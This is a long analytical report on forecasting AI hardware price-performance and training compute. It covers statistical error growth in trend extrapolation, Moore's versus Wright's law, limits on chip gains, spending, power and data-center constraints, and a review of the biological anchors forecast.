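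But production cost depends partly on market conditions, as the surge in memory prices shows, and it leaves out research and development, which chip designers must recover somehow. The chip is also only one part of the cost of computing. Nvidia's gross profit on a B200 is about $25,600, which adds about 88 cents to the hourly cost at the return and lifetime used above. The more expensive GB300 rents for a little over $3 an hour. Once Nvidia's profit on boards and networking is included, selling everything at production cost might lower that rent by between a quarter and a half, much less than the fivefold markup on the chip suggests.

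A long-run forecast can combine the two prices by starting from current contract rents, applying a rate of technical progress measured in production costs, and treating any change in margins as a separate, one-time shift. The second step is weak because Epoch AI's estimates of component costs go back only to 2024, which is too short a period to establish a rate.

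## Whether a past rate predicts the next one

Most forecasts of the cost of computing extend a growth rate from past data. This makes sense if the measured rate is accurate, the process behind it continues, and errors do not build up too fast over the forecast period.

For AI chips, the measured rate is only moderately accurate. Recent estimates run from about 30% to 50% a year, at which computing per dollar would grow between 14-fold and 58-fold over ten years. A forecaster can narrow this range by using the number format and price that apply to the buyer, but the samples are small, so some uncertainty will remain.

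Nordhaus's data since 1945 allow a rough test of whether a past growth rate predicts the next one. Suppose a forecaster had assumed, every ten years from 1955 to 1995, that the growth rate of the past decade would hold for the next. The forecasts made in 1955, 1965 and 1975 would have been too high by factors of 1.3, 1.8 and 4.5. The 1985 forecast would have been too low by a factor of about 190, because growth jumped from 24% to 110% a year, and the 1995 forecast would have been too high by a factor of 3.7. The exact figures depend on where Nordhaus placed the breaks between periods, but even a decade of data was a poor guide to the next decade when the rate changed.

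### Why a confidence interval is not a forecast interval

Del Sozzo and colleagues' rate of 41% a year has a 90% confidence interval of about 38% to 44%. The interval measures only how precisely the data determine the average rate from 2007 to 2025, and its calculation treats deviations from the trend as independent of each other. Compounding both ends over ten years gives 25 to 38 times as much FP16 speed per dollar, but that range does not account for anything that happens after 2025.

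A regression on time treats every deviation as temporary:

**ln(cost in year t) = a + μt + error**

If a shortage pushes the price 20% above the trend, this model predicts that the price will be back on the trend a year later. In a random walk with drift, each year starts from where the last one ended:

**ln(cost in year t) = ln(cost in year t − 1) + μ + shock**

Here μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and is negative when costs fall. After the same shortage, this model predicts that the price will fall at the usual rate from its new, higher level. Shocks therefore add up, and the forecast becomes less certain with each year ahead, even if the forecaster knows μ exactly.

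Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived how fast the error grows. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, m the number of past yearly changes in the data, and τ the number of years ahead, then:

**expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)**

The τ term in the brackets comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from the error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data.

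Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They used six years of data at a time to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Yearly changes were correlated, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Adding a correlation parameter, θ, of 0.63 brought the predicted errors into line with the actual ones. Over long horizons, the correlation multiplies the squared error by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), which is 1.9 when θ is 0.63. Estimating θ directly from the individual series gave an average of only about 0.25, but Farmer and Lafond considered the series too short to estimate it well.

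Applying the formula to AI chips requires a value for K. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are more volatile, with K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost. For a gain of 41% a year, that fall is 0.342 and K is 0.28. Del Sozzo and colleagues' data span 18 yearly changes, so for a ten-year forecast the term in brackets is 10 + 100/18, or 15.6. The standard error is 0.28 × √15.6, or 1.10. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard errors each way, which is 1.82 in logarithms, or a factor of about six.

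| Years ahead | Central forecast of gain per dollar | Range from the regression's interval | 90% range, independent shocks | 90% range, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4-fold | 1.38 to 1.44 | 0.9 to 2.3 | 0.9 to 2.3 |
| 5 | 5.5-fold | 5.0 to 6.2 | 1.7 to 18 | 1.2 to 25 |
| 10 | 31-fold | 25 to 38 | 5 to 190 | 2.7 to 350 |

The widest ten-year range corresponds to average growth of between 10% and 80% a year. K is the least reliable input, because transistors were much less volatile than the fitted line implies, and AI chips may be too. But even if K is only 0.14, the ten-year range with correlated shocks is 9-fold to about 100-fold, far wider than the regression's interval.

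These ranges may also understate the risk that progress stalls. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved significantly over the whole period. A forecaster partway through that period could not have known which to drop. Even among the technologies they kept, Farmer and Lafond found some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

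Forecasts improved as Farmer and Lafond increased m, the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, from 4 to 16, so on average the older data still helped. This favors estimating AI chip trends from long periods over short ones. Under the formula, a ten-year forecast based on three yearly changes has nearly three times the expected squared error of one based on 18.

### Does progress follow time or production?

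Extrapolating a yearly rate assumes that costs fall with the passage of time. In this literature, "Moore's law" is the name for any steady exponential fall in cost, not just for the doubling of transistor counts. The main alternative comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft, and makes cost depend on how many units the industry has produced so far:

**cost = k × (cumulative production)^(−w)**

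Each doubling of cumulative production then lowers the cost by the same percentage. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated w at 0.85 for transistors and 0.68 for DRAM, the standard memory chip, so each doubling went with a cost reduction of 44% for transistors and 38% for DRAM.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared the two laws and several others on 62 technologies. For each year, Nagy and colleagues fitted every law to only the earlier data and forecast the later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind, and the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. A law that combined time and cumulative production fitted the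 past well but forecast so badly that they removed it from the comparison.

Wright's law and Moore's law perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by r a year, Wright's law implies that the logarithm of cost falls by w × r a year, a constant rate, as in Moore's law. For transistors, w × r is 0.849 × 0.582, or 0.494, and the logarithm of cost actually fell by 0.498 a year. Booms and slumps in production could make the two laws' predictions differ, but cumulative production smooths out these swings. For hard disks, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.31 for production and only 0.13 for cumulative production.

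A good fit to Wright's law doesn't prove that production causes progress either. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that a lower price can also raise production, because people buy more. In the extreme case, customers spend the same total every year, so unit sales rise exactly as fast as the price falls. The estimated w would then be close to 1 even if nobody learned anything from making the product. The estimate for transistors is fairly close to 1. Their production grew by 0.585 a year in logarithms while their cost fell by 0.498, so most of the growth in units could reflect falling prices.

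For AI chips, the choice of law matters a great deal if the growth rate of production changes. Suppose production has doubled every year while computing per dollar rose by 41% a year. Wright's law then fits with w = 0.342/0.693, or 0.49. Under steady doubling, this year's output is half of everything produced so far. If output then stayed flat for ten years, cumulative production would grow only sixfold, and computing per dollar would grow by 6^0.49, or 2.4 times.

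| Yearly production over the next ten years | Gain per dollar, Moore's law | Gain per dollar, Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 31-fold | About 200-fold |
| Doubles every year, as before | 31-fold | 31-fold |
| Stays at the current level | 31-fold | 2.4-fold |

Under Wright's law, a stall would slow progress gradually, with the annual gain falling from 22% in the first flat year to 4% in the tenth. If spending on AI slowed, developers would then have less money, and each dollar would buy less computing than the old trend implied.

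Nagy and colleagues note that only technologies whose production did not grow exponentially could show whether Moore's law or Wright's law predicts better, and their data included too few of these. Until better evidence exists, Moore's law is adequate for a forecast that assumes the chip industry keeps growing at its recent pace. A forecast that assumes a sharp change in spending should show results under both laws.

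### Two past forecasts

AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (November 2017) reported that computing had become ten times cheaper about every four years for a quarter of a century, but that the same improvement was now taking 10 to 16 years for the best GPUs. Annual growth in performance per dollar had dropped from 78% to between 15% and 26%. The estimate used theoretical peak speeds in FP32. A second dataset, of Passmark benchmark results, showed a tenfold gain every 12 years.

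Katja Grace, who announced the finding, called the prices and speeds "a real mess" and warned that half a factor of ten could be lost in the noise (Grace, 2017). According to AI Impacts, the researchers looked for errors whenever a result seemed unbelievable, so the errors that remained were probably those that made the results look plausible.

The finding held up well for the hardware it covered. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu later found that the FP32 speed per dollar of the best-value GPUs rose by 26% a year from 2006 to 2021, or tenfold in ten years. But the finding was too pessimistic for AI hardware. By Epoch AI's comparison, the GB300 of 2025 was about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016. The 2017 rates would have produced a four- to eightfold gain over those nine years, and the older rate a gain of about 180-fold. Tensor cores, which arrived in 2017, account for most of the gain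 that the 2017 rates missed. FP16 speed per dollar grew by about 26% a year between the V100 and the B200, which both have tensor cores, and this is again at the top of the 2017 range.

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) made an earlier forecast of computer prices to help project economic growth. Musick and Webre (2002), in *The Role of Computer Technology in the Growth of Productivity*, could choose between two past rates. Quality-adjusted computer prices had fallen by 14.4% a year from 1973 to 1994 and by 24.2% a year from 1995 to 2001. If continued until 2012, the first rate would make a given amount of computing about 5 times cheaper, and the second about 16 times cheaper.

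The CBO assumed a rate between the two, slightly closer to the slow one. Musick and Webre reasoned that better technology and stronger competition would last, but that some causes of the recent price falls would not. For example, the Asian currency crisis had made imported components cheap, and memory makers had built too many factories.

Coyle and Hampton's later figures for CPUs allow a partial check. The cost of a given level of processor performance fell by 36% a year until 2005 and by 19% a year afterward, an average of about 25% a year for 2002–12. Prices of whole computers probably fell more slowly. A path between the two past rates was therefore a sensible choice, although the actual decline was fast at first and then much slower.

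The same paper's technical outlook turned out worse. Intel had announced that it would double the clock speed of its best processors every two years until at least 2007, a more than fivefold increase. Clock speeds stalled around 2004 because faster chips would have used too much power. Musick and Webre described six technical challenges in chipmaking, from lithography to testing, but power was not one of them. They saw weaker competition between Intel and AMD as the main risk for microprocessors. Engineers' plans can thus be as unreliable as a fitted trend, particularly when few people are watching the limit that matters.

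### Gains that can repeat and gains that cannot

Musick and Webre separated lasting causes of progress from temporary ones, and the same approach is useful for AI chips. The two are sometimes hard to tell apart. For example, Musick and Webre wrote that PC makers' move to cheaper assembly methods was a one-time change but could take so many years that it looked like steady progress.

The largest one-time gain in AI chips was the tenfold improvement from specialization, which came from FP16 hardware and tensor cores that Nvidia can't introduce again. Nvidia has also made room for AI circuits by giving less space to others. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's best chips in FP64, the 64-bit format that many scientists need, peaked with the H100 in 2022. By 2025 AMD's MI355X was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's B300 in that format. Once a chip has almost no FP64 circuits left,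 removing the rest frees little space.

Number formats can't keep getting shorter. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and only two more are possible before a number has a single bit. Even if AI models could use such short numbers and each halving doubled the speed, the total gain would be fourfold, or 15% a year over ten years. Developers who train in FP16 can still get a one-time gain from existing formats. On the B300, moving to FP4 would raise peak speed about sixfold.

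Transistor density is the classic example of a repeatable gain, because each new manufacturing process can improve on the last. By Nvidia's specifications, the V100 of 2017 had 21 billion transistors on one die, and each of the two dies in the B200 of 2024 has 104 billion on a similar area, an increase of about 26% a year. From the H100 of 2022, which had 80 billion, to the B200, the increase was only about 14% a year, partly because the B200 uses a refined version of the H100's process. Higher density lowers the cost of computing only if the price of a finished wafer rises more slowly than the number of transistors on it.

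Dies can't get much bigger, because the equipment that prints circuits onto a wafer can expose only a limited area at a time, and Nvidia's largest dies are already close to that limit. Nvidia therefore joined two dies in one package, beginning with the Blackwell generation. Manufacturers can add more dies in later generations, but this raises a chip's speed much more than its speed per dollar, because the buyer pays for the extra silicon. The savings come from smaller dies, which are less likely to contain a defect, and from fast links inside the package, which use less power than links between separate chips.

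Power use has also risen, and for the fastest chip of each year it has trended upward by 8.6% a year. The C870 of 2007 used 171 watts and the B300 uses 1,100. Another increase by the same factor would bring a single package to about 7,000 watts, all of which the owner would have to supply and then remove as heat.

Energy efficiency has contributed much more than extra power. FP16 operations per watt grew by 55% a year among the fastest chips, or by about 37% a year without the tenfold gain from specialization. Because operations per watt grew faster than operations per dollar of purchase price, electricity has probably become a smaller part of the cost of an operation, unless power prices rose sharply. Efficiency can't improve forever. At full speed, the B300 uses about 0.5 trillionths of a joule per FP16 operation, about 170 million times the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit at room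 temperature. The practical limit is much closer, because each operation erases many bits and real transistors and wires need far more than the minimum to work reliably. Some models of AI progress, such as GATE, cap hardware efficiency for this reason.

| Source of improvement | Estimated size so far | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 hardware and tensor cores | About 10-fold | Used up |
| Formats shorter than FP16 | About 6-fold on the B300 | At most two more halvings |
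| Sparsity | 2-fold, if the data allow it | Used up at the current pattern |
| Denser transistors | 5-fold per die, 2017–24 | Repeatable, possibly at a slower pace |
| More dies per package | 2-fold | Repeatable, but raises the price |
| Power per chip | 6-fold, 2007–25 | Limited by cooling and electricity supply |

The rows overlap and should not be multiplied together. A second die, for instance, also accounts for some of the increase in power.

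A forecaster could subtract every gain that can't be repeated. For Nvidia's datacenter chips, removing the tenfold gain from specialization lowers the growth in FP16 speed per dollar from 41% to about 24% a year, which compounds to 9-fold over ten years instead of 31-fold. This could make the forecast too low, because computing has advanced through one such change after another, from vacuum tubes to transistors to chips with many cores. A forecaster in 2016 who had subtracted past one-time gains would have missed the gain from tensor cores. Farmer and Lafond's finding that longer histories give better forecasts also favors leaving these changes in the data.

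But using the full 41% means assuming that another tenfold gain will arrive within about 18 years, and one example is weak evidence of how often such gains occur. The lower rate is the better central estimate for the next few years, because any new design that could matter by then would already have to be well advanced. Over longer periods, the case for including some unknown future gain is stronger, and both rates fall well within the random walk's range.

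## From price-performance to the compute available for training

The compute in a training run equals the money spent on the run multiplied by the operations that each dollar buys. Written out in full:

**training compute = spending × (peak speed / price) × useful life × share of peak achieved**

The term in brackets is the chip's price-performance, and the useful life is in seconds. Suppose a chip with a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network. If it runs for four years at 40% of its peak, it does about 10²³ operations, or 2.5 × 10¹⁸ per dollar. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then uses up about $40 million worth of hardware. If the chip becomes obsolete after three years, the same run costs a third more.

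Spending here means the part of the hardware's value that a training run uses up, which is far less than the purchase price. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the final training run cost $40 million, including electricity. For the four models the paper studies in most detail, energy made up 2% to 6% of the total development cost.

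Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses value at the rate at which newer hardware improves, rather than over a fixed life, so the rate of improvement enters the calculation twice. A chip loses value at a rate of 0.26 a year if price-performance grows by 30% a year, and 0.40 if it grows by 49%, so an hour on the same chip costs about 50% more in the second case. Faster depreciation raises the level of costs but not their growth, as long as the rate stays constant.

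Because a laboratory buys thousands of identical chips, the hardware rate it needs is the ratio trend for those chips.

### What has driven the growth

If the useful life doesn't change, the growth factors of the other terms multiply. Epoch AI estimates that training cost grows 3.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.49-fold, which together give roughly the fivefold annual growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, price-performance accounts for about a quarter of that growth (0.399/1.609).

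This agreement is weak evidence for the 49% rate, because a hardware rate of 30% also fits. It gives annual growth in training compute of 4.6-fold, within Epoch AI's 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The share of peak speed that training runs achieve may also have risen. Epoch AI found an increase of about 10% a year, though from only 22 models. Including that increase gives 3.5 × 1.30 × 1.10 = 5.0, and hardware then accounts for only about 16% of the growth.

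The same growth can be split into physical quantities. For leading models since 2018, Epoch AI estimated:

| Factor | Yearly growth | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | About a quarter |
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | About two fifths |
| Training time | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | About a third |

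The three factors multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold growth in training compute in the same data, because many models lack figures for at least one factor. The first row measures speed per chip, not per dollar, so it includes gains that buyers paid for through higher prices. It matches Del Sozzo and colleagues' 41% for speed per dollar only by coincidence.

Training time cannot keep growing at this pace, because longer runs must start earlier, with older chips and training methods. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and cannot upgrade either during the run. Starting L years before that date gives L years of computing but multiplies the combined efficiency of chips and methods by e^(−qL), where q is the yearly rise in the natural logarithm of that efficiency. The run's effective compute is therefore proportional to L × e^(−qL), which is largest when L =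 1/q. Epoch AI assumes that training methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so q is 1.40 and the best length is 8.6 months. It expects the longest runs to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The rate of hardware improvement barely affects this limit, which is 8.8 months at 30% a year and 8.0 months at 49%. In Epoch AI's data for the largest language models since 2020, training time has grown 1.4-fold a year. If that growth stopped, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

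### When the hardware rate matters

Over five years, growth of 49% a year produces twice as much computing per dollar as growth of 30%, since (1.49/1.30)⁵ is 1.98. Training compute that grows fivefold a year doubles in about five months, so the choice between the two rates shifts a five-year forecast by only about five months. Even the widest five-year range from the random-walk model, a factor of about 4.5 in each direction, equals less than a year of growth in training compute. An error in forecasting spending can easily matter more than the choice between the two rates. If a forecaster assumes that training cost grows threefold a year instead of 3.5-fold, the forecast will be wrong by a factor of 2.2 after five years.

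The hardware rate becomes more important as spending slows. If the logarithm of spending rises by s a year and that of price-performance by h, a tenfold gain in compute takes 2.303/(s + h) years:

| Yearly growth in spending | Tenfold time, hardware at 30% | Tenfold time, hardware at 49% | Difference | Hardware's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 1.5 years | 1.4 years | 1.5 months | 17% to 24% |
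| 1.7-fold | 2.9 years | 2.5 years | 5 months | 33% to 43% |
| 1.2-fold | 5.2 years | 4.0 years | 15 months | 59% to 69% |
| None | 8.8 years | 5.8 years | 3 years | 100% |

As long as budgets keep growing as fast as they have since 2020, a forecaster should put more effort into projecting spending than into refining the hardware rate. If budgets level off, the hardware rate determines almost the whole result, and the range of 30% to 49% a year for that rate leaves the date of the next tenfold gain uncertain by three years.

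### Prices and spending affect each other

The table changes one rate while holding the other constant, but in practice the two are linked. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes computing costs as falling sharply while usage grows even faster, so that total spending keeps rising. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

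The effect of a lower price on the quantity of computing bought depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε. If the quantity buyers want is proportional to price^(−ε), then halving the price multiplies it by 2^ε. With ε at 1, buyers spend the same total and get twice the computing. With ε at 1.5 they get 2.8 times as much, because they also spend more, and with ε at 0.5 they get only 1.4 times as much. The sensitivity figures above assume ε is 1, so they understate the importance of the hardware rate if demand is more elastic.

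Rising spending on computing does not by itself show that lower prices led buyers to spend more, because models also became more useful, which would have raised demand at any price. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Much of the money for new computing comes from such growth or from investors who expect more of it.

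High spending can also raise prices. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) reports that GPU-hour prices had risen by about 30% so far that year, and names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes. A renter who doubled its budget while prices rose by 30% would have got only 1.54 times as much computing. Forecasts that combine rapid growth in spending with a trend in launch prices therefore overstate compute during a shortage. Over longer periods, they could understate it if the extra production lowers costs, as Wright's law implies.

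### One run, one company and the world

Forecasts of "AI compute" can refer to a single training run, to everything a company uses, or to all the AI chips in the world. The usual unit for the larger totals is the H100 equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The table converts these totals into the operations they could do in a year, assuming 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100 in 16-bit arithmetic and 40% of peak:

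| | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run (xAI's Grok 4) | – | 5 × 10²⁶ in total |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 2.2 × 10²⁸ a year |
| Five leading developers | 6.1 million | 7.7 × 10²⁸ a year |
| All AI chips in operation | About 16 million | 2.0 × 10²⁹ a year |

The figure for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI. The world total comes from Epoch AI's May article, which assumes that chips come into use three months after they are sold. With a six-month delay, the total would be about 12 million. The company figures are median estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). These estimates are uncertain. For example, the 90% interval for OpenAI is 1.25 to 2.19 million.

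A training run the size of Grok 4's would use only about 2% of the computing that OpenAI's chips could do in a year. Companies use the rest to serve customers and do research. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between the two in 2025. Epoch AI's earlier work found that most of the research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model, including failed attempts, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run.

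Anthropic is the clearest evidence that a company's largest training runs need not grow with its budget. Its spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That spending has grown fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Yet most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, its chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). That count includes reinforcement learning, which follows the initial training on text, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). At the costs calculated earlier for the GB300 and Vera Rubin, 10²⁶ operations cost $20 million to $49 million, at most half a percent of Anthropic's spending in that quarter.

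A forecaster who starts from a company's total budget therefore has to multiply it by the share spent on the training run. Raising that share from 1% to 10% would increase the run's compute by as much as six to nine years of hardware progress would.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, which casts some doubt on the recent part of the fivefold trend. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has little data on closed models after early 2025. If the largest run had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would now use about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, some 50 times the upper bound for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The trend describes 2020 to early 2025 well, but it is less certain for 2026.

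Leading laboratories have also increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, while the world's AI compute tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if two laboratories with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute kept quadrupling theirs each year while the world total kept tripling, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the world total.

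Hardware progress contributes more to that total. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown by about 70% a year. Multiplying that growth by a 1.49-fold yearly improvement in price-performance gives a factor of about 2.5, which matches the yearly growth since 2024 in the computing power of newly sold AI chips. Epoch AI's sales data show that spending on AI chips rose at a similar pace, from about $22 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly 75% a year. The industry is therefore close to the second row of the sensitivity table, where hardware supplies up to 43% of the growth.

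For compute across the whole industry to keep growing fourfold a year, capital spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year if hardware price-performance improves by 49% annually, or 3.1-fold if it improves by 30%. Starting from the $1 trillion that Epoch AI suggests for 2027, spending would reach about $7 trillion or $9 trillion by 2029. Since $1 trillion is almost 1% of the world's yearly output, neither total is plausible unless AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

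If spending on chips stopped growing, the world's stock of compute would still grow, because companies would keep adding chips. After a year in which the stock tripled, chips bought that year make up two thirds of it. If yearly spending then stayed flat for five years and nobody retired any chips, the stock would grow about 14-fold if price-performance improved by 49% a year and 9-fold if it improved by 30%. The amount of compute bought each year would grow about 7-fold or 4-fold over the same period.

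### Chips, electricity and construction

The identity assumes that a developer can buy as much computing as it can afford, but factories and power connections limit how much is for sale. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

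Supply can still increase quickly. Broadcom doubled TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents, with 65% more chips and a shift to newer designs. But demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A laboratory that wants to grow fourfold while chip sales grow 2.5-fold has to outbid other buyers.

Electricity can limit compute even when chips are affordable. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity of a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record computing capacity has doubled every seven. Those rates equal 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold growth a year, so computing capacity per watt at the largest sites rose by roughly 40% a year. OpenAI's power capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, while its computing capacity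 grew 17-fold by Epoch AI's estimate. A developer with a fixed power supply benefits from chips that perform more operations per watt, but not from cheaper chips that use just as much energy per operation. Where power is scarce, forecasts should use the trend in energy efficiency instead of price-performance.

A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, the capacity of the largest data center would double about every 11 months, slower than the seven-month trend. Other projects might finish sooner than planned, but a site of this size that nobody has started yet is unlikely to be ready by then.

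The size of the largest site does not yet limit the largest known training runs. Running at 40% of its peak performance, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training in about ten days, and developers can split a run across several sites.

Analysts disagree about whether money or physical capacity is the tighter constraint. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck, citing Jensen Huang's estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt and McKinsey's projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which would cost about $7 trillion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes the opposite for the near term. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, yet lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion. About $34.5 billion of that pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, and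 $15.2 billion pays for data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity.

This is one company's experience during a boom, and its suppliers carried much of the risk. Broadcom backed $30 billion of the TPU debt. Most of the backed debt pays 5.75% interest, while lenders without Broadcom's support, who are also repaid last, receive 8.5%. The case shows that a fast-growing laboratory can borrow several times its revenue, but not that the whole industry could do so every year. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which further growth would depend more on borrowing or savings.

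Most of the large data centers that will open by 2028 are already under construction, so for the next two years, chip orders and construction schedules are a better guide to the available compute than a budget multiplied by price-performance. That calculation becomes more useful over longer periods, when higher spending can pay for new factories and power plants.

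## Forecasts and models that take the hardware rate as an input

Multiplying a budget by the operations each dollar buys gives an amount of compute. Forecasters usually also want to know when AI will reach a certain level of ability, or how much of its progress comes from software. Their models combine the hardware rate with other assumptions, which determine how much an error in that rate changes the result.

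### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, published *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. The report estimated when a developer could afford the compute to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would profoundly change the economy. As Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains, the framework treats compute as a key bottleneck. Cotra used six comparisons with biology, such as the computing done by a human brain, to estimate how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods. She then projected how much would be available:

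**available compute = spending × operations per dollar × gain from better algorithms**

Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025 and that this number would double every 2.5 years (32% growth a year) up to a ceiling of 10²⁴. At a constant rate, hardware would reach the ceiling around 2078, so the ceiling hardly affects forecast dates before the middle of the century. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists the other inputs. Spending on the largest training run would start at $1 billion in 2025 and double about every 2.5 years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years. Cotra's best guess was a 46% chance that the required compute would be attainable by 2050, and her overall median date for transformative AI was also 2050.

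A simplified version of the model shows what each input does. Suppose the compute requirement is such that these inputs meet it exactly in 2050. With algorithms halving the requirement every three years, available compute doubles 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.33 = 1.13 times a year, or about 28 times between 2025 and 2050. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Input changed | New value | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2050 |
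| Growth in operations per dollar | 49% a year | 2047 |
| Growth in operations per dollar | 18% a year (doubling in 4.1 years) | 2054 |
| Growth in operations per dollar | None | 2064 |
| Operations per dollar in 2025 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 2047 |
| Doubling time of spending | 8.4 years | 2058 |
| Gain from algorithms | Threefold a year | 2037 |

The calculation leaves out the cap on spending. Once spending reaches the cap, it grows only as fast as the economy, which Cotra put at 3% a year. Hardware then supplies about half of the remaining growth instead of a third, so an error in the hardware rate shifts a late forecast date more than an early one.

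The doubling times of 4.1 and 8.4 years come from a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. About 30 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, answered each question. When Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's full model, the chance of having enough compute by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the median date for TAI moved to around 2090. Their answers about spending accounted for the largest part of that shift.

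Part of the disagreement about hardware arose because the two sides were forecasting different things. Tournament participants forecast the lowest retail price of a given speed on a widely used processor. Cotra also counted gains specific to machine learning, such as lower-precision arithmetic. Some forecasters also used old data and unknowingly predicted future prices above current ones.

In 2022 Cotra raised the starting value almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, but kept the growth rate the same. Nvidia's A100 was two to three times as powerful as the V100, her earlier reference, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental prices she had assumed, and training runs were achieving about half of peak speed instead of a third. Together, these changes raise operations per dollar by a factor of 6 to 14. In the simplified model, the new starting value brings the date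 forward by three years. Cotra moved her own median ten years earlier, to 2040, so most of the change must have had other causes.

Cotra's hardware forecast was good by the standards of technology forecasts. At the 2026 rents discussed earlier, a dollar bought about 2 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations on Nvidia's GB300, five times her original figure for 2025 and about half her revised one. Her growth rate of 32% is at the low end of the estimates for AI chips, about 30% to 50%.

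Cotra's largest error was in algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she was close on both spending and hardware prices, but she expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, and it improved by about 200%. Compute adjusted for better algorithms grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. She had written that she spent the least time on the algorithmic estimate, and she had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers. Tom Davidson extended her model in 2023, and when John Crox reran that version with Epoch AI's data, the forecast date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030.

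The blogger Nostalgebraist had objected that the model was little more than the assumption that Moore's law would continue. The table gives this limited support, since removing all hardware progress delays the forecast date by 14 years but does not eliminate it. Marius Hobbhahn's criticism has held up better. He pointed out that Cotra's model used single values for the hardware and algorithm rates instead of probability distributions, which made its results look more certain than they were.

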